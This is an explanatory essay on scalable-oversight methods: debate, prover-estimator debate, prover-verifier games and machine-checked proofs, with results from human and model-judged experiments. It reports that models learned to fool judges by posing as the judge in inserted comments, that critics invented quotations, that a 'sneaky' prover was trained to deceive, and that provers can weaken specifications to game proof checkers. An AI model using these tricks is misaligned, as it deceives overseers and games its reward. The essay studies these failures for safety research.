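Some oversight schemes are designed to make false answers lose, rather than to measure quality directly. In a debate, a second model earns its reward by exposing the first model's errors. In a prover-verifier game, a small checker learns to reject wrong solutions while a larger model learns to write solutions that the checker can follow. In formal verification, a program checks every step of a mathematical proof.

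### The debate game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two models against each other. Both models see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge picks the winner. One model's win is the other's loss, so the two can't both gain by colluding. The scheme depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, a liar expects to lose to an honest opponent, so both models do best by telling the truth.

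Counting primes shows how a judge can settle a question without doing most of the counting. There are 168 primes below 1,000. Suppose one debater claims 170. It must also give a count for each half of the range, and the two must add up to 170, so at least one is false. If it claims 97 primes below 500, when there are 95, the opponent challenges that count and the debater has to split it again. After at most ten rounds, the dispute is about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

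Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, debate lets a judge with a modest amount of computation settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. ("Modest" here means growing polynomially with the size of the question.) A judge who looks at one model's answer without a debate can settle only questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.

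They also tried the game on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels, which the two debaters chose. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The debaters could not fake the pixels, a protection that a debate in words lacks.

The theorem establishes a penalty for lying only in equilibrium, and it assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. An opponent who can't count the primes below 500, for example, doesn't know which half of the count to challenge.

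### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people, mainly about counterintuitive physics questions. Dishonest debaters could often build an *obfuscated argument*, in which both sides know there is an error but neither can find it.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. An honest debater can run a quick test that proves the number has factors without revealing them. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but knowing which one to attack in round after round would amount to factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool anyone, because the two debaters' arguments look so different,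 but the physics arguments were harder to tell apart.

They also give a recipe for the dishonest debater, who picks a subclaim, argues for it, and repeats. Each subclaim is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is only about 1 in 1,000. The debater can then use the false ones to support the wrong answer without knowing which they are.

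Honest arguments can look just as fragile. Barnes and Christiano examined two that each already had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. A judge who is 99% sure of each of 30 independent claims can be only 74% sure that all of them hold. When one side insists that there must be a mistake somewhere and the other denies it, the debate looks much the same to the judge whether the argument is honest or not. A debater can therefore lie without penalty, even against an opponent who knows it is a lie.

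Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed the need for unlimited computing power. In their protocols, the honest side can always win with a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in steps that a human could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this written argument can be too long for a model to produce, even when its own reasoning was short. The judge does not need to read all of it, however. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) analyses how many bits of a debate a judge has to inspect, and concludes that even complex tasks need very few human judgements.

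### Making the prover find the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the short debates and change who has to find the flaw. One model, the *prover*, answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims. The other, the *estimator*, only assigns probabilities to them. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong and declares it too low or too high. The debate continues inside that subclaim until it reaches something a human can judge. At that last step the prover earns

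c × (t − p),

where p is the estimator's probability, t is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and c is +1 for "too low" and −1 for "too high". The estimator loses the same amount.

Suppose an obfuscated argument has ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% probability. If the prover picks one and declares that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, for an average of zero. Declaring that 90% is too high also averages zero. The prover could expect a gain only if it found the flaw in its own argument. An honest prover whose ten subclaims are all true would gain 0.1 every time by declaring the estimates too low.

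In the full protocol, the prover is also rewarded at the start if its answer agrees with the estimator's first guess, and in the middle rounds for inconsistencies between the estimator's successive probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can always find probabilities that the prover can't, on average, distinguish from the truth. However, the estimator needs more computing power than the prover to do this, by a factor that grows as 2³ᑫ for q subclaims. The factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so each claim has to be split into only a few subclaims.

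The protection has a drawback for honest provers, since an estimator can also defeat a true argument by slightly doubting many subclaims at once. The theorem therefore assumes *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. In one of the paper's examples, two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works and the claim is that a majority do, which gives a ρ of 4. A chain of ten steps that must all hold has a ρ of 10, because ten separate 10% doubts can be enough to overturn the conclusion.

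An honest prover with a ρ-stable argument of depth d can expect to earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. With a depth of three, that is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ is 10. The estimator's errors have to be smaller than this for the reward to distinguish true answers from false ones, and its computation grows with the inverse square of the permitted error. Raising ρ from 4 to 10 therefore multiplies the computation by about 1,500.

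Stability is needed only so that true answers can win. If an argument is unstable or obfuscated, the estimator can still beat a false answer, but a true answer that has only unstable arguments loses as well. (An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that broke the main theorem, and the version of July 2026 corrects this.)

The training result also describes an equilibrium. It assumes that the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator responds as well as it can, that the prover can answer its own subclaims, and that the human's final judgement is correct. Under these assumptions, the prover's answers are correct with probability greater than 1 − 5ε. The designer sets the error level ε, and a smaller ε makes the other requirements stricter.

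### When people judge

Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether people judge debates well enough. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human debaters argued over questions about a story, quoting evidence from it, and debate improved the judges' accuracy. An earlier team had found no significant improvement with the same set of stories. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists likely reasons for the difference: judges in the 2023 experiment couldn't read the story at all, could question the debaters, and decided when to end the debate.

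Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several experiments in which the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and judges did worse with the consultant than with a debate.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with people. Across five experiments, 507 people judged arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. One copy of the model defended a true statement and another defended a false one, each in three turns of at most 100 words. Judges chose between the statements before and after reading the arguments.

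| Judge | What the judge read | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Group of people, weighted vote | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate helped people judge more accurately, while consultancy did not. But single judges started below the 50% accuracy expected by chance, and more than half of their improvement only brought them up to that level. A debater defending the false statement won 42% of the time. If a win is worth one point, lying lowered a debater's average score by 0.15 points per debate with a single judge and by 0.31 with a weighted vote.

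The results for AI judges were mixed. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, but Carro and colleagues found no comparable gain in most of their tests with models. Larger panels of models didn't significantly help either. When the judges on a panel were copies of one model and discussed the case, a minority gave in to the majority more often when it had the right answer than when it had the wrong one.

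Debaters can also sway judges with rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one debate over who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used padding, needless jargon, fallacies, or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's opinion. These devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. Estimates for the individual devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant. The 8.6-point figure may overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it had already swayed at least one AI judge.

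The two experiments used different questions, so any comparison is rough. But if the liar alone used the devices, a shift of 8.6 points would be enough to erase the honest side's lead with Carro and colleagues' single judges. If both sides used the devices equally, the effects might cancel out.

### When models judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps an AI judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Compared with consultancy, debate improved the judge's score (an average of how well it identified right and wrong solutions) by about 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no significant difference in the other two.

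Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. The gains came mostly from judges accepting fewer of the wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable gain. These conditions are only a plausible hypothesis, because there were just five pairings and the successful ones also had the most capable models.

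All these judges read debates between models that had not been trained to win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the ordinary version, the model's reward was r, the rate at which the judge approved its solution. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was 1 − r.

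Without the critic, the model learned to fool the judge by inserting comments in which it posed as the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as at the start for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained with the answer key. It also stayed near its peak, which matters most where there is no answer key, because a developer then can't tell when to stop training.

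Kenton and colleagues also told the model to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, with or without a critic, and brought accuracy back to roughly its normal peak. So under this judge, giving true answers was initially the easier way to earn reward. They call this a mild test, because an instruction is much easier to train away than a learned habit of deceiving.

The critic's side of the game was less reassuring. It earned 1 − r even when the solution was correct, so the rules never rewarded it for conceding. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance between critic and solver. When the researchers weakened the judge by not letting it reason before its verdict, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge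 often believed them. Letting the solver reply partly offset this. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will by default produce a critic that manipulates the judge, unless developers restrict the players.

In practice, debate penalizes lying only if the judge can check the critic's objections. If the judge can't, both sides have a reason to bluff.

### Writing for a small checker

A *prover-verifier game* also trains a strong model against a weaker one, but here the weaker one learns too. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, started from the problem that solutions can become harder to follow as models improve at getting the right answer. Their training repeats two steps:

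1. A small verifier learns to predict whether solutions are correct.
2. A "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover learns to write incorrect ones that it also accepts.

During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People checking solutions under time pressure also judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as training went on, which suggests that those solutions had become easier to read. They judged the sneaky prover's solutions less accurately.

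Only the honest solver can lose accuracy, because it gets no reward for a correct solution that the verifier rejects. Suppose a model can solve 80% of problems in a terse style or 75% in a plain one, and the verifier accepts 60% of correct terse solutions and 90% of correct plain ones. The average reward per problem is 0.48 for the terse style and 0.675 for the plain one, so training favors the plain style even though it lowers accuracy by five percentage points. The sneaky prover has no accuracy to lose because it is trained to give wrong solutions. That training also made it better at deceiving people, so the developer has to be sure that the model it deploys is the honest solver.

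The verifier can learn only if someone knows which training solutions are correct. During training, the helpful prover loses its reward for a false answer because the answer key shows the answer is wrong. On new problems without an answer key, a false answer is penalized only if the verifier, or the person reading, is good enough to catch it.

### Proofs that a computer checks

A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated definitions and axioms, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's competence. Persuasion and padding have no effect, and if a model submits a million bogus proofs, all of them will fail. A model therefore can't pass off a false proof, whatever anyone else does, as long as the checker has no bugs and the model can't tamper with it.

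The reader still has to check which statement the proof proves, which is easy when the statement is short. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a proof of 13 million lines, with 29,500 intermediate theorems, that Claude wrote in 11 days. Nobody needs to read those lines to trust the result, because the theorem takes one line to state: no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2.

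For software, the statement (the *specification*) is much harder to get right, and gaming shifts from the proof to the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that a model rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug. They cite another team's test, in which a model had to translate the deliberately false step "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" into formal language. (The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45.) The model declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, since 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9. Anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false step became provable, and a sound checker would be right to accept the proof.

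Such mismatches are common. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent that produced valid formal statements for 89.5% of graduate-level mathematics problems but faithful ones for only 60.5%, so about a third of the statements that passed the computer's check differed in meaning from the original problems. The description of the program can also be wrong. When researchers asked leading LLMs to write formal models of real systems, the results scored close to 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the code. Claude's formal model of one widely used system was essentially copied from the appendix of the paper the system's design is based on. LLM judges can catch some faulty specifications, but in one study they missed a quarter of them.

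The largest example so far prevents much of this. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). They concern the compiled code that the processor runs, so they don't depend on Claude's description of the program. The specifications came from existing *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed a library random input to see if it crashes. According to OpenNET's Russian news report, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the tests were converted to specifications automatically. That leaves a model little room to choose an easier statement to prove. Claude also found and fixed hundreds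 of bugs that the random tests had missed.

Fixing the specification this way means that it covers very little. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs for 239 test programs, with inputs under 64 megabytes, running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. Within those limits, each program always exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs cover every input up to the size limit, whereas a unit test would try only a few.

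None of this means that a library gives the right output. An image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would never crash, and could satisfy the same property. A model rewarded only for no-crash proofs could therefore make a difficult library do less instead of fixing it, and the checker would accept the result. Preventing this requires a specification of the correct output. OpenNET reports one case with such a specification, in which Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, conforms to its published standard. Most software has no standard that precise. seL4 is an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines with a proof that it does exactly what its specification requires. Experts spent years on that specification before any proof could be useful.
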